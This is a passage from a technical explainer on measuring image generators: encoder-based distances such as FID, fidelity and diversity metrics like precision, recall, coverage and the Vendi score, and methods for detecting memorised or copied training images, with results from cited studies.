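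But developers now use DINOv2 to build generators too. RAE-XL generates embeddings of a pretrained encoder, normally DINOv2, and a decoder turns them into pictures. Its ratio is better than BAR-L's on DINOv2, at 2.11 against 3.29, but worse on CLIP, at 7.87 against 5.98. This resembles the case of Projected FastGAN and FID. Either ratio could be misleading, but DINOv2 doesn't provide an independent measure of a generator trained on its embeddings.

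Yang and colleagues suggest averaging the FD ratios over six encoders (Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP 2 and CLIP), which makes it harder for a generator to do well by exploiting what one encoder misses. The average would have shown the problem with the model that had unnatural colours, for example, because it rose from 13.7 to 50.7 after the extra training.

The six encoders do not contribute equally to the average. For the small pMF, the ratios are 1.98, 1.93, 10.13, 13.81, 31.03 and 23.30, in the order above. SigLIP 2 and CLIP together contribute 66% of the total, so a large improvement on either of them moves the average more than a perfect score on Inception-v3 would. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios would fix this, because halving any ratio would then change the average by the same amount. The average also has the same limitations as the Fréchet distance, and Yang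 and colleagues say that it should not replace human evaluation.

If none of these encoders was used to train the generator, reporting the CLIP ViT-L/14 and DINOv2 scores separately is more informative than averaging them, because an average would hide any disagreement. If an encoder was used in training, its score shows whether the training worked, and the other encoders' scores better indicate whether the images improved.

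None of these four studies asked people to compare encoders on text-to-image models. The Muse test, in which CMMD agreed with raters and FID did not, covered two versions of one such model. The choice of reference set adds another difficulty for text-to-image models. Yang and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with FD-loss on two reference sets, one of 3 million web photographs and one of 60,000 stylised images made by GPT-4o. In their examples, the first version's images tended to look like photographs and the second's like illustrations. A low distance to the stylised set would mean that the second version had learned the intended style, but people would probably not judge its images to be real photographs.

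## Separating lost variety from poor image quality

A distance between two sets measures how much they differ but not in what way. A generator can score poorly because its images look wrong, because it leaves out some kinds of image, or for both reasons.

### Two faults with the same distance

The toy reference set has embeddings at 0°, 60° and 120° on a circle. A generator with outputs at 0°, 60° and 60° makes flawless images but omits one type. Its W2², worked out earlier, is 1/3.

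Another generator makes all three types, but every image has the same flaw, such as smeared texture. Suppose the flaw has its own axis, perpendicular to the plane of the circle, and each embedding tilts 33.6° towards that axis. The embedding still has length 1, and its cosine with the original is 5/6, so the squared distance is 2 − 2 × 5/6 = 1/3. The nearest reference to each output is its own original, so matching them gives the smallest mean squared distance, and W2² is again 1/3.

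| Outputs | W2² | FD | Average squared distance, output to nearest reference | Average squared distance, reference to nearest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type missing | 0.333 | 0.301 | 0 | 0.333 |
| All types, each flawed | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

In larger sets, the individual errors can be much smaller. If one output in 100 is a distance of 1 from its match and the rest are perfect, W2² is 0.01, the same as if every output were 0.1 away from its match.

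Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, point out that such distances are symmetric, so swapping the two sets leaves the score unchanged. A generator that omits a type found in the reference set can therefore get the same score as one that adds a type the reference set lacks. In their example with real generators, images from IMM, which can generate an image in one step, look more varied than those from BigGAN, an older GAN, but IMM has a worse FID (8.11 against 6.67).

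In the table, only the distance from outputs to references distinguishes lost variety from poor image quality. The distance from references to outputs is the same for both, because a reference image lacks a close match whether the generator never produces that type of image or produces it badly. A measure of variety based on this distance is therefore also affected by image quality.

### Precision, recall, density and coverage

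Researchers first proposed separating the two faults with a curve, but according to *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025), practitioners have preferred single numbers. The usual version, which Kynkäänniemi and others introduced in 2019, draws a ball around every embedding. The ball's radius is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour in the same set, so balls are small where images are crowded and large where they are sparse. Precision and recall then count which images fall inside the other set's balls:

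precision = share of generated images inside at least one real ball

recall = share of real images inside at least one generated ball

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, found that these measures can fail to recognise two identical distributions and are sensitive to outliers. They proposed two replacements that use only the balls around real images:

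density = average, over generated images, of (number of real balls containing the image) / k

coverage = share of real balls that contain at least one generated image

Precision and density are meant to measure fidelity, and recall and coverage to measure diversity. With CLIP, the calculation takes four steps:

1. Embed equal numbers of real and generated images with the same model and preprocessing, and scale the vectors to unit length.
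2. For each image, find its k-th most similar neighbour in its own set and record their cosine.
3. Compare the two sets. If a photograph's recorded cosine is 0.80, a generated image lies inside its ball when their cosine is at least 0.80.
4. Repeat the calculation with a second set of real images in place of the generated ones, to get a baseline.

In the toy example, the scores depend heavily on the size of the balls. With k = 1, each reference image has a ball of radius 1. The flawed outputs lie 0.58 from their originals, so precision, recall, density and coverage are all exactly 1 even though every image is wrong. If each reference point stood for a thousand nearly identical photographs, the balls would be tiny and the flawed set would score 0 on all four metrics, while the set with the missing type would keep its precision and density but lose about a third of its recall and coverage.

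### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng introduced a measure of variety that needs no reference set in *The Vendi Score* (2022). It starts with a table K of the similarities between all N images in a set, where each image has a similarity of 1 with itself. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues of K/N, which add up to 1, then

Vendi score = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ )

The result is the effective number of distinct images. If all images are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the score is 1. If no two images are at all similar, all N eigenvalues are 1/N and the score is N. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026), for example, computes a separate score for each prompt from eight images, so each score ranges from 1 to 8.

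With cosine similarity, the toy reference set has a Vendi score of 2, because its three embeddings lie in a plane and partly resemble one another. The set with a missing type scores 1.67, and a fully collapsed set scores 1. The flawed set scores 2.08, slightly more than the reference, because the flaw adds a new direction. The score therefore distinguishes lost variety from poor image quality in this example, but it doesn't penalise bad images, so it needs to be used with a measure of fidelity and compared with the reference set's score.

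For unit-length CLIP embeddings, a program can compute the score from the table of average products of pairs of embedding coordinates, which is 768 × 768 for ViT-L/14. This table has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the full N × N table, so the score cannot exceed 768, however many images there are. CLIP embeddings lie in a narrow cone, which lowers the limit much further. The largest eigenvalue is at least the average similarity, which was 0.47 for the everyday photographs. Even if the remaining 53% of the eigenvalue total were spread evenly over the other 767 directions, the score could not exceed about 67.

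Some evaluations use a Gaussian kernel instead of the cosine. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) uses a width of 5 for CLIP embeddings. If the vectors had length 1, every pair would have a similarity of at least 0.92, which would push the Vendi score towards 1. As with CMMD, the width has to suit the scale of the vectors.

A cheaper alternative is the average cosine distance between pairs of images. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, note that for unit-length embeddings it equals the total variance:

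average of (1 − cosine) = 1 − ‖mean‖² = total variance

They use it with DreamSim embeddings to track how much variety a generator loses when it is trained further to produce images that score highly on an automatic reward. Adding a penalty on the output distribution preserved up to 29% more variety at the same reward than the usual penalty.

The average distance and the Vendi score often agree. *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy* (2026) compared them on DINOv2 embeddings for 161 saved versions of a generator and found an absolute correlation of 0.98. But the average distance hardly changes once a set is fairly varied. A set with equal numbers of 10 completely dissimilar kinds of image has an average distance of 0.90 and a Vendi score of 10. With 100 kinds, the average distance is 0.99 and the Vendi score is 100. *The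 Vendi Score* describes a molecule generator whose lack of variety showed up in the Vendi score but not in the average similarity.

### A diffusion transformer with strong guidance

At each step, a guided diffusion model makes two predictions of how to remove noise, one with the label and one without, and guidance moves the image further along the difference between them. The table gives the human error rate and scores computed on DINOv2 embeddings for the two versions of the diffusion transformer DiT that Stein and colleagues tested, with guidance at 1.5 and 4. The last column gives the scores of real photographs from ImageNet's validation set.

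| | Guidance 1.5 | Guidance 4 | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error rate | 28.6% | 33.0% | |
| Precision | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Density | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Coverage | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| FD on DINOv2 | 79.4 | 99.2 | 21.0 |

Stronger guidance made the images more realistic, and precision and density rose as expected. Recall fell sharply, matching the visible loss of variety within each class, but coverage did not fall. Coverage counts a real image as covered if at least one output lies in the ball around it. One output can lie in many balls at once, so a generator that crowds its images together can still cover most real images. FD rose by a modest 25%, which left the strongly guided model second best of the 11 ImageNet generators.

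The Vendi score gives opposite answers depending on which images it covers. Stein and colleagues computed it within each class, using 100 images per class and averaging the results, and then over 50,000 images from all classes together:

| Encoder | Images covered | Training images | Guidance 1.5 | Guidance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Within a class | 13.74 | 10.17 | 5.72 |
| DINOv2 | Within a class | 15.93 | 14.17 | 5.61 |
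| Inception-v3 | Within a class | 6.04 | 5.50 | 3.25 |
| CLIP | All classes | 36.6 | 27.6 | 31.9 |
| DINOv2 | All classes | 762.5 | 688.5 | 671.5 |
| Inception-v3 | All classes | 88.6 | 89.0 | 129.9 |

Within classes, guidance lowered the score for every encoder. Across all classes, it raised the score for CLIP and Inception-v3 but lowered it slightly for DINOv2. Stein and colleagues explain that the overall score mostly measures differences between classes, which guidance can increase even as it removes differences within them.

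Four images with two-dimensional embeddings are enough to reproduce this. Suppose class A has embeddings at 0° and 60°, and class B at 60° and 120°. Each class has a Vendi score of 1.75, and the four images together score 1.94. If guidance moves both A images to 15° and both B images to 105°, each class's score falls to 1, but the overall score rises to 2 because the classes no longer overlap.

A text-to-image generator takes prompts instead of classes, and varied prompts can hide the same problem. *Scendi Score* (2024) separates variety due to the prompts from variety due to the generator. It removes the variation in the CLIP image embeddings that the prompt embeddings account for.

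### How well CLIP registers variety within a class

CLIP is trained to match images with captions, which seldom mention details such as a dog's pose or coat, so its embeddings may understate a loss of variety within a class. The embeddings would then vary almost as much if a generator always drew dogs in the same pose. A loss of variety in settings should be easier to detect, because captions often mention the setting.

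The guidance comparison supports this only weakly. The average Vendi score within a class fell by 44% on CLIP, which is less than the 60% on DINOv2 but still a large drop. It fell by 63% on ConvNeXt, which was trained on category labels and should be even less sensitive than CLIP to differences within a category, so training on captions can't be the whole explanation.

*Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* provides further evidence that CLIP embeddings can reflect variety within one category. It adjusted a setting that trades variety for typical-looking faces in StyleGAN3, a GAN trained on face photographs, and found that scores computed on CLIP embeddings rose as the faces became more varied. *DiRe* (2025), which describes a way to shrink training sets to a few images per class, recomputed coverage and Vendi scores with CLIP ViT-B/32 and reached the same conclusions as with its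 original network. Neither test shows whether CLIP embeddings would reflect a subtle loss of variety.

Human ratings of variety suggest that subtle losses are hard to detect with any encoder. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) asked people to compare the variety in sets of images and checked how often Vendi scores on different embeddings agreed with their judgments. Agreement was much worse when the sets differed only slightly. Inception embeddings worked well for generators that made nearly the same image each time, but not when the background changed while the animal stayed the same. Raters judged variety in one attribute, whereas an embedding mixes all attributes together.

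### Outliers, dimension and sample size

An outlier is far from its neighbours, so it gets a very large ball. A corrupted picture among the real images can therefore make bad outputs count as realistic, and a bad output can inflate recall by covering real images far away. Density reduces the effect of real outliers, since each real ball adds only 1/k to an output's score, but high scores for some outputs can offset zeros for others. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) give an example with three outputs and k = 2 in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*. Two outputs lie in three balls each and score 3/2, while the third lies in none and scores 0. The average is 1, the ideal value, although a third of the outputs are bad.

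Oversized balls are a bigger problem in high dimensions, because a ball's volume grows as its radius to the power of the dimension. In 50 dimensions, a ball with a 10% larger radius has 117 times the volume. Vashist and colleagues tested the effect by adding noise to the compressed versions of 5,000 web images and using the originals as the reference set. As the noise grew, the damage became visible, but precision and recall on DINOv2 embeddings stayed at 1.00. The test is lenient because each damaged image had its own original in the reference set, while ordinary generated images have no such original.

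The scores also depend on k. Vashist and colleagues used Inception embeddings to compare 10,000 outputs of a one-step generator with 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Increasing k from 1 to 10 raised precision from 0.52 to 0.95, recall from 0.44 to 0.91 and coverage from 0.50 to 1.00. The precision of 0.52 at k = 1 is not a bad result, because real photographs scored only about 0.51 against other real photographs in a related test with the same k.

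Three further tests by Vashist and colleagues used real photographs in place of generated ones, with k = 3. When they removed classes, recall fell, as it should, from 0.71 with all 1,000 classes to 0.36 with 100. When they kept all the classes but increased the share of images that came from 100 of them from 10% to 90%, recall rose slightly, from 0.71 to 0.74, while FID worsened from 0.76 to 26.6. When every photograph appeared five times, recall was 0, because an image whose nearest neighbours are its own copies has a ball of radius zero.

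Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that all current fidelity and diversity metrics are flawed. They collected failures reported in earlier papers, added some of their own, and turned them into tests on artificial data with 30 pass-or-fail criteria. Of the six fidelity measures, density passed the most criteria (18), and precision passed 11. Of the six diversity measures, coverage and one of its variants passed the most (13 each), and recall passed 9. None of the 12 detected a large difference in one dimension among many identical ones, and none settled to a stable value once the samples exceeded 1,000 points. They conclude that these measures can't show whether a generator is good in absolute terms, and that using them to compare generators is safe only if the known failures don't apply.

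They respond to the objection that artificial data are unrealistic by arguing that a measure that fails in simple cases is unlikely to work in complicated ones. This is a reasonable warning, but the number of failures doesn't measure how unreliable a score is on images. One test compares points on two spheres of different radii, which can't happen with unit-length CLIP embeddings because they all lie on the same sphere. Four of the 30 criteria are meant only for tables of data. The test where the data differ in a single dimension is more worrying, since a generator could plausibly get everything right except one feature.

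The Vendi score was not among the 12, but it also depends on sample size. It can't exceed the number of images, so scores for sets of different sizes are not directly comparable. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* proposes using only the largest eigenvalues, which can be estimated more reliably from a limited sample.

### Proposed repairs

Salvy and colleagues limit how much any one image can contribute. Their Clipped Density caps each output's score at 1, so the example with three outputs gets 2/3 instead of 1. It also caps the radius of each ball at the median radius and divides the result by the score of the real images. Clipped Coverage counts how many outputs lie in each real ball instead of checking for at least one:

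unscaled score = average, over real balls, of min( number of outputs in the ball / k, 1 )

A correction then makes the score fall linearly as bad images replace good ones, so a score of 0.7 means the same coverage as a set of 70% real images and 30% useless ones. Clipped Density was the only fidelity measure that behaved as expected in all of Salvy and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. They also report good results on Räisä and colleagues' tests.

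*CADMA* (2026) prevents one output from covering many real images by counting each output only once. It pairs real images one to one with outputs inside their balls and finds the largest possible number of pairs. This resembles the matching behind W2, except that distance only determines whether a pair is allowed. If ten real balls contain the same single output and nothing else, ordinary coverage counts all ten real images, while *CADMA* counts one. The other nine go into a separate score for kinds of image that the generator makes too rarely, and surplus outputs go into another for kinds it makes too often.

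On CIFAR-10, the method found that StyleGAN-XL generated too many red cars, too few ostrich-like birds and no roosters. The score for rare kinds excludes real images with no generated image nearby, so it can fall when a rare kind disappears completely, even though the main coverage score gets worse.

*CADMA* tested nine measures of coverage on artificial clusters and CIFAR-10 photographs, replacing good samples step by step so the correct score was known in advance. The average error was 0.213 for recall, 0.209 for coverage, 0.035 for Clipped Coverage and 0.027 for *CADMA*. The difference between the last two is small, and Clipped Coverage was more accurate in one of the four tests. Salvy and colleagues designed Clipped Coverage to change linearly in this kind of test, so its lead over the older measures may be smaller on real generators.

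Vashist and colleagues replace the balls with two average distances: from each output to its nearest real image (Chamfer-Fidelity) and from each real image to its nearest output (Chamfer-Coverage). These are the nearest-neighbour scores from the toy example without the squares. On DINOv2 embeddings multiplied by 100, one-step IMM and BigGAN have similar fidelity distances (80.5 and 81.8), but IMM's coverage distance is much lower (60.0 against 70.7), reflecting the greater variety that FID missed. Chamfer-Coverage also worsened when a few classes dominated the photographs, an imbalance that recall had not detected.

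But on its own, Chamfer-Coverage can't distinguish missing images from flawed ones, as the toy example shows. If only the coverage distance is high, the generator is omitting some kinds of images. If both distances are high, its images are poor, and it may also be omitting some kinds. Even two sets of real photographs have nonzero distances between them, so these distances need a baseline that compares real images with real images, using the same number of images.

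The published tests of all three repairs used Inception or DINOv2 embeddings. The formulas work unchanged on CLIP embeddings, but *CADMA*'s default of k = 70 was chosen on DINOv2 and would need checking. One way to check it is to confirm that two sets of real photographs get a coverage score close to 1.

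## Memorisation and copying

When the training set is the reference, a generator can improve its score by copying training images. In the extreme case, it only replays them, like the lookup table of Theis and colleagues.

### Why replaying the training set gets a perfect score

A program that outputs each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images once produces the same embeddings as the training set. Every output has a match at distance zero, and the means and covariances are identical, so W2² and FD are both 0 with any encoder.

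Stein and colleagues measured the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 between CIFAR-10's training images and its official test images, which come from the same source, and got 31.07. The best of their 13 CIFAR-10 generators scored 141.65. By this measure, a program that only replays the training images beats both, although it has learned nothing. Extrapolating to infinitely many images lowers the test images' score to 1.03, so nearly all of the 31.07 is sampling error. The replay program avoids this error because it also reproduces the chance peculiarities of the training sample.

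Copying has a smaller advantage when the training set is larger, but the advantage does not disappear. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, and evaluators usually generate only 50,000. A program that output 50,000 random training images would not score exactly 0, but on average it would score better than 50,000 new photographs. Its FD ratio would be below 1, like those of some recent generators on Inception-v3.

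### Why occasional copies barely change the score

Real generators rarely copy the whole training set. Suppose that 10,000 outputs have an average matched squared distance of 0.4 from the reference images, and that 0.5% of them, or 50 images, then become exact copies. The squared distance of each copy falls from 0.4 to 0, so W2² falls by 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002, to 0.398. A different resizing method could easily change the score by more than that, and the small drop caused by copying looks like an improvement. The copying still matters to the owners of the 50 photographs, even though the other 9,950 outputs are new.

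Averages of nearest-neighbour similarities have the same weakness. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) reports an average CLIP cosine to the nearest ImageNet training image of 0.850 for generated images and 0.890 for validation photographs, and concludes that the generator is firmly in the non-memorising regime. The comparison does rule out wholesale copying, but if 0.5% of the outputs were exact copies, the average would rise only from 0.850 to about 0.851. About 27% of the outputs would have to be copies for the average to match that of the photographs.

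### Comparing training images with held-out images

One way to detect copying is to measure the distance twice, once to the training images and once to an equally large held-out set from the same source. A generator that has learned only what the two sets have in common should be equally far from both, apart from chance. If the distance between the two sets is 0.50, a program that replays the training set scores 0 against the training images and 0.50 against the held-out ones, which reveals the copying.

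The gap would be only about 0.002 in the example with 50 copies, which is too small to reveal rare copying. A generator that makes poor images also shows little gap, because its images are far from both sets. A gap can appear without copying if the generated images are closer to the training images in general but don't reproduce any of them. If the two sets differ in size or content, the gap partly reflects that difference.

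Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, dealt with image quality by using two scores together. They studied programs that generate three-dimensional shapes such as chairs and cars. To measure quality, they generated shapes from the test set's prompts and computed the Fréchet distance to the test set, which copying training shapes does not directly improve. To measure memorisation, they found the nearest training shape for every generated shape and every held-out shape, and compared the two lists of distances. With m generated and n held-out shapes, let U be the number of pairs, one shape from each list, in which the generated shape lies farther from the training set. The standard form of this test, the Mann–Whitney test, gives

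Z_U = (U − mn/2) / √( mn(m + n + 1)/12 )

If generated and held-out shapes are equally far from the training set, U is about half of all mn pairs and Z_U is about 0. A negative Z_U means that the generated shapes tend to be closer to the training set. LAS-Diffusion, an early generator whose chairs were nearly identical to training chairs, scored −7.02 on chairs with 100 shapes in each list, so the generated chair was farther from the training set in only about 21% of pairs.

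A Z_U of 0 or more can mean that the generator makes new shapes or that it makes bad ones, so Pu and colleagues compare Z_U only between models with similar distances to the test set. They trained a model on 50,000 shapes and found that its test-set distance stopped improving after about 200,000 steps. Further training mostly increased memorisation. It kept lowering both Z_U and the distance to the training set, so the training-set distance alone would have been a misleading measure of progress.

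They then trained the same model on randomly rotated shapes. It took 350,000 steps to reach a similar test-set distance, but its Z_U was −1.66, versus −3.12 for the original. Each list contained 2,500 shapes, so these values correspond to about 48.6% and 47.5% of pairs, both slightly below the neutral 50%. If 0.5% of the outputs were copies, Z_U would fall by only about 0.3, so this approach also fails to detect rare copying.

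### Searching for copies in CLIP space

The usual way to find individual copies is to embed every training image, find the one most similar to each generated image, sort the pairs by similarity and inspect the closest ones. CLIP seems convenient for this because an evaluation with FD-CLIP has already computed the embeddings.

An image's nearest neighbours in CLIP space are mostly images of the same subject. For a generated golden retriever on a lawn, they are photographs of golden retrievers on lawns, and a true copy may be among them. The validation photographs in *Generative Modeling via Drifting* are not copies of training images, yet their average similarity to the nearest training image is 0.890, so a threshold of 0.9 would probably flag many ordinary photographs. Even a cosine similarity above 0.95 does not prove copying, since CLIP-blind pairs reach that level but differ visibly in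 details such as orientation.

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, compared ten encoders on two kinds of search. In one, the right answers were different photographs of the same thing. In the other, they were images that shared copied content, which the researchers made by cutting and pasting or by having a diffusion model repaint part of a photograph. The table shows some of the scores for a small CLIP model and for SSCD, an encoder built for copy detection. A score of 100 means every search listed all the right answers first.

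| What the search should find | CLIP | SSCD |
|---|---|---|
| Other photographs of the same Paris landmark | 68.9 | 45.8 |
| The same toy or product in another setting | 73.2 | 53.5 |
| A photograph with a square patch from the query image | 59.5 | 89.8 |
| A photograph with an altered object or background from the query image | 20.4 | 67.0 |
| An image that keeps one patch, with the other 80% repainted | 8.8 | 96.1 |

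CLIP did better when images had the same subject, but SSCD did much better when they had the same picture content, which is the case that matters when searching for copies.

### How copy-detection encoders differ

Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022) designed SSCD at Meta to recognise banned pictures that people edit and upload again. Their paper, *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, counts two images as copies only if both come from the same two-dimensional original. Two tourists' photographs of the Eiffel Tower are not copies of each other, but a cropped and recoloured version of either photograph is a copy of it.

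SSCD learns by matching a picture with an altered version of itself instead of with a caption. The alterations include cropping, flipping, blurring, rotation, colour changes, and added text or emoji. Some training images combine two pictures, by blending them or pasting a rectangle from one into the other, so that the encoder learns to recognise partial copies. The loss has nearly the same form as CLIP's. To get a low loss, the encoder has to distinguish a photograph of a dog from every other photograph in the batch, including those of similar dogs.

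A second term in the loss pushes different images apart:

entropy loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log( distance from image i to its nearest non-copy )

The logarithm makes the push strongest between images that are very close together. Increasing the distance to an image's nearest non-copy from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the loss as much as increasing it from 0.5 to 1. When Pizzi and colleagues gave this term more weight, the encoder became better at detecting copies and worse at sorting ImageNet photographs into categories. This suggests that the two tasks conflict, since placing all golden retrievers close together helps with sorting but makes copies harder to detect.

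SSCD can also adjust each similarity for how common the generated image is, by subtracting a multiple of that image's average similarity to its nearest neighbours in a large background collection. Suppose the multiple is 1 and two outputs each have a similarity of 0.6 with a training image. A plain blue sky with a background similarity of 0.55 gets an adjusted score of 0.05. An unusual scene with a background similarity of 0.2 gets 0.4, which is much stronger evidence of copying.

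The choice of encoder can reverse a conclusion about memorisation. Pu and colleagues also trained an image generator on pictures of their 3D objects and computed its Z_U with two encoders. Z_U was −8.71 with SSCD, which indicates strong memorisation, and +8.58 with DINOv2, which indicates none. In their examples, the generated pictures replicated training pictures, which agrees with the SSCD result.

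Like CLIP, SSCD describes a whole image with one vector, and Somepalli and colleagues explain why that makes partial copies hard to find. If a generator combines a car from one photograph with a tree from another, the output should be close to both photographs. But then the photographs must also be close to each other, even though they have nothing in common. For example, if the output is 0.3 from each, they can be at most 0.6 apart, which for vectors of length 1 means a cosine of at least 0.82. Comparing the images piece by piece and keeping the best match avoids the problem. With this method, the encoder DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, found partial copies about as well as SSCD in most of the tests.

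SSCD also produces false alarms. To build a large image collection, *MONET* (2026) used SSCD to remove 5.22 million near-duplicates that a simpler method had missed, but found that it also gave scores above 0.9 to different images made from the same template. In one example from *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026), the three highest SSCD scores for a generated image were 0.386, 0.352 and 0.342, which leaves little room for a threshold between a match and a non-match. Studies also use different thresholds, such as 0.5 and 0.75, so their counts of copies are not comparable.

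### A pixel distance that adjusts to the image

Pixel comparisons can detect exact copies better than embeddings can. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) searched the outputs of diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 and first tried a fixed threshold on pixel distance. They measured the distance between images a and b as √( Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d ), where d is the number of pixel values, so it lies between 0 and 1. Even with a strict threshold of 0.05, nearly all the matches were plain blue skies and green landscapes. CLIP distance did not identify the copies reliably either.

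They then divided each distance by what would be normal for that image:

calibrated distance = ℓ(x̂, x) / ( α × average of ℓ(x̂, y) over the n training images y nearest to x̂ )

Here x̂ is the generated image, x is a training image and ℓ is the pixel distance. With α = 0.5 and n = 50, a value below 1 means that the training image is less than half as far from the generated image as the 50 nearest training images are on average. Other choices of α and n gave similar results.

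In one example, a generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image and about equally close to many others. If its average distance to the 50 nearest training images was 0.065, its calibrated distance is 0.06 / (0.5 × 0.065) = 1.85. A true copy was slightly farther from its nearest training image, at 0.07, but more than 0.2 from almost all the others. If its average distance to the 50 nearest was 0.2, its calibrated distance is 0.07 / (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.70.

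Other studies compare only the two nearest training images. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) counts an output as memorised if

(distance to nearest)² ≤ c × (distance to second nearest)²

for a fixed c between 0 and 1. This version fails if the training set contains the same image twice, because a copy is then equally close to both. *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) therefore removes near-duplicates from the training set before applying such a test. Averaging over 50 neighbours tolerates a few duplicates, but not dozens. If a training image appears 50 times, all 50 distances are the same and the calibrated distance is 2, however close the copy is. This is a serious gap, since duplicated images are the ones that generators copy most.

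Stein and colleagues applied the calibrated distance to all 41 of their generators. Because ImageNet has few images per category, they compared each ImageNet output with only three neighbours from its own category. They found no conclusive pixel-level copies outside CIFAR-10. Some ImageNet and bedroom outputs closely resembled a training image, but often in categories where the training images looked almost alike. They recommend reporting the share of copies found in this way, although the search is laborious and needs tuning for each dataset.

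### What searches have found

Carlini and colleagues generated about a million images with models that had each trained on half of CIFAR-10, and found copies of 1,280 different training images. They also generated about a million images with each of seven published models:

| Generator | Type | FID | Training images copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 2.9 | 150 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 4.6 | 57 |
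| E2GAN | GAN | 11.3 | 95 |
| NDA | GAN | 12.6 | 70 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 13.0 | 49 |
| OpenAI-DDPM | Diffusion | 2.9 | 301 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 3.2 | 232 |

The generators with the best FIDs copied the most training images, but FID does not predict how many a generator will copy. StyleGAN-ADA and OpenAI-DDPM have the same FID, but OpenAI-DDPM, a diffusion model, copied twice as many.

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" tested Stable Diffusion, which was trained on 160 million images, by generating 500 images from each of the captions of its 350,000 most duplicated training images. It looked for captions that gave nearly the same picture at least 10 times out of 500, since new images should differ from one attempt to the next. Among the 175 million outputs, it found copies of 94 training images by pixel distance and 15 more by eye. Imagen, a larger Google model, copied 23 of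 the 1,000 images tested. Imagen also reproduced 3 of 500 unusual images that appeared only once in its training set, whereas Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 such images.

Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, studied generators that build an image from a sequence of tokens, much as language models write text. For each model, they chose 5,000 ImageNet training images that seemed likely to have been memorised, supplied the first tokens of each and let the model complete the rest. They counted a completion as a copy if its SSCD similarity to the original was at least 0.75. By this measure they recovered 698 training images from VAR-d30, 36 from RAR-XXL and 5 from MAR-H. The same procedure reproduced no validation images, so supplying part of the picture does not by itself explain the high similarities. Smaller versions of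 the three models yielded no copies. The 698 images do not show how often VAR-d30 copies in ordinary use, where nobody supplies the beginning of a training image.

There is less evidence on commercial services because outsiders rarely have access to the training data. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) uses only 10 images that Midjourney v6 appears to have memorised, compared with 74 for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

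Copying can be measured as a share of the training images or of the outputs. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) defines a metric for brain scans as the percentage of training images with at least one duplicate among the outputs. This percentage can rise but not fall as the generator makes more images, so it means little without the number of outputs. The share of outputs that are copies does not have this problem, but it does not show whether a generator copies one image many times or many images once.

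### Why automatic memorisation scores failed

Several scores claim to measure memorisation without a manual search. Stein and colleagues tested three of them against the share of copies that they had found with the calibrated distance:

- The percentage of authentic samples counts an output as authentic unless it is closer to its nearest training image than that image is to its own nearest neighbour in the training set.
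- The C_T score computes Z_U separately in different regions of the embedding space and combines the results. Negative values indicate copying.
- The percentage of overfit Gaussians places a Gaussian around each output and counts those that fit individual real images suspiciously closely.

A controlled test used a face generator that could reconstruct training images with varying accuracy. As the reconstructions became more exact, the percentage of authentic samples fell from nearly 100% to 20%, and C_T went from positive to clearly negative. The percentage of overfit Gaussians rose only slightly.

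The 13 CIFAR-10 generators were a harder test, because only a small share of their outputs were copies. C_T changed in the expected direction as that share rose with most encoders, but the other two scores showed no consistent relation to it. Stein and colleagues then replaced the training set with test images that the generators had never seen. A measure of memorisation should have changed sharply, but C_T and the percentage of authentic samples barely changed, so they were mostly measuring something other than memorisation. This substitution test does not apply to the overfit Gaussians.

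Artificial data in two dimensions help explain what the scores respond to. The real points came from five clusters, with 1,000 points for training, and the "generators" were simple rules:

| Generator | Authentic samples | C_T | Overfit Gaussians | Modified C_T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws new points from the true clusters | 41.2% | −0.23 | 60.1% | 0.05 |
| Outputs only the five cluster centres | 20.0% | −16.14 | 60.0% | −0.86 |
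| Replays training points | 0% | −25.26 | 89.7% | −16.71 |
| Spreads each cluster 4.5 times too widely | 77.3% | 18.42 | 55.2% | 1.37 |

C_T indicates strong copying for a generator that outputs only the cluster centres, even though that generator does not use the training points. The centres lie where training points are densest, so they are closer to a training point than a typical new point is. The percentage of authentic samples is also lower for the perfect generator than for the one that spreads its points too widely, because widely spread points are far from the training points.

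Strong guidance makes DiT's images more typical of their category. It lowered C_T on DINOv2 from 34.3 to −43.3, although Stein and colleagues found no conclusive pixel-level copies with or without strong guidance. Poor image quality raises C_T. All 13 CIFAR-10 generators had a C_T above 40, including those that had produced exact copies, probably because small flaws moved most of their images away from the real ones.

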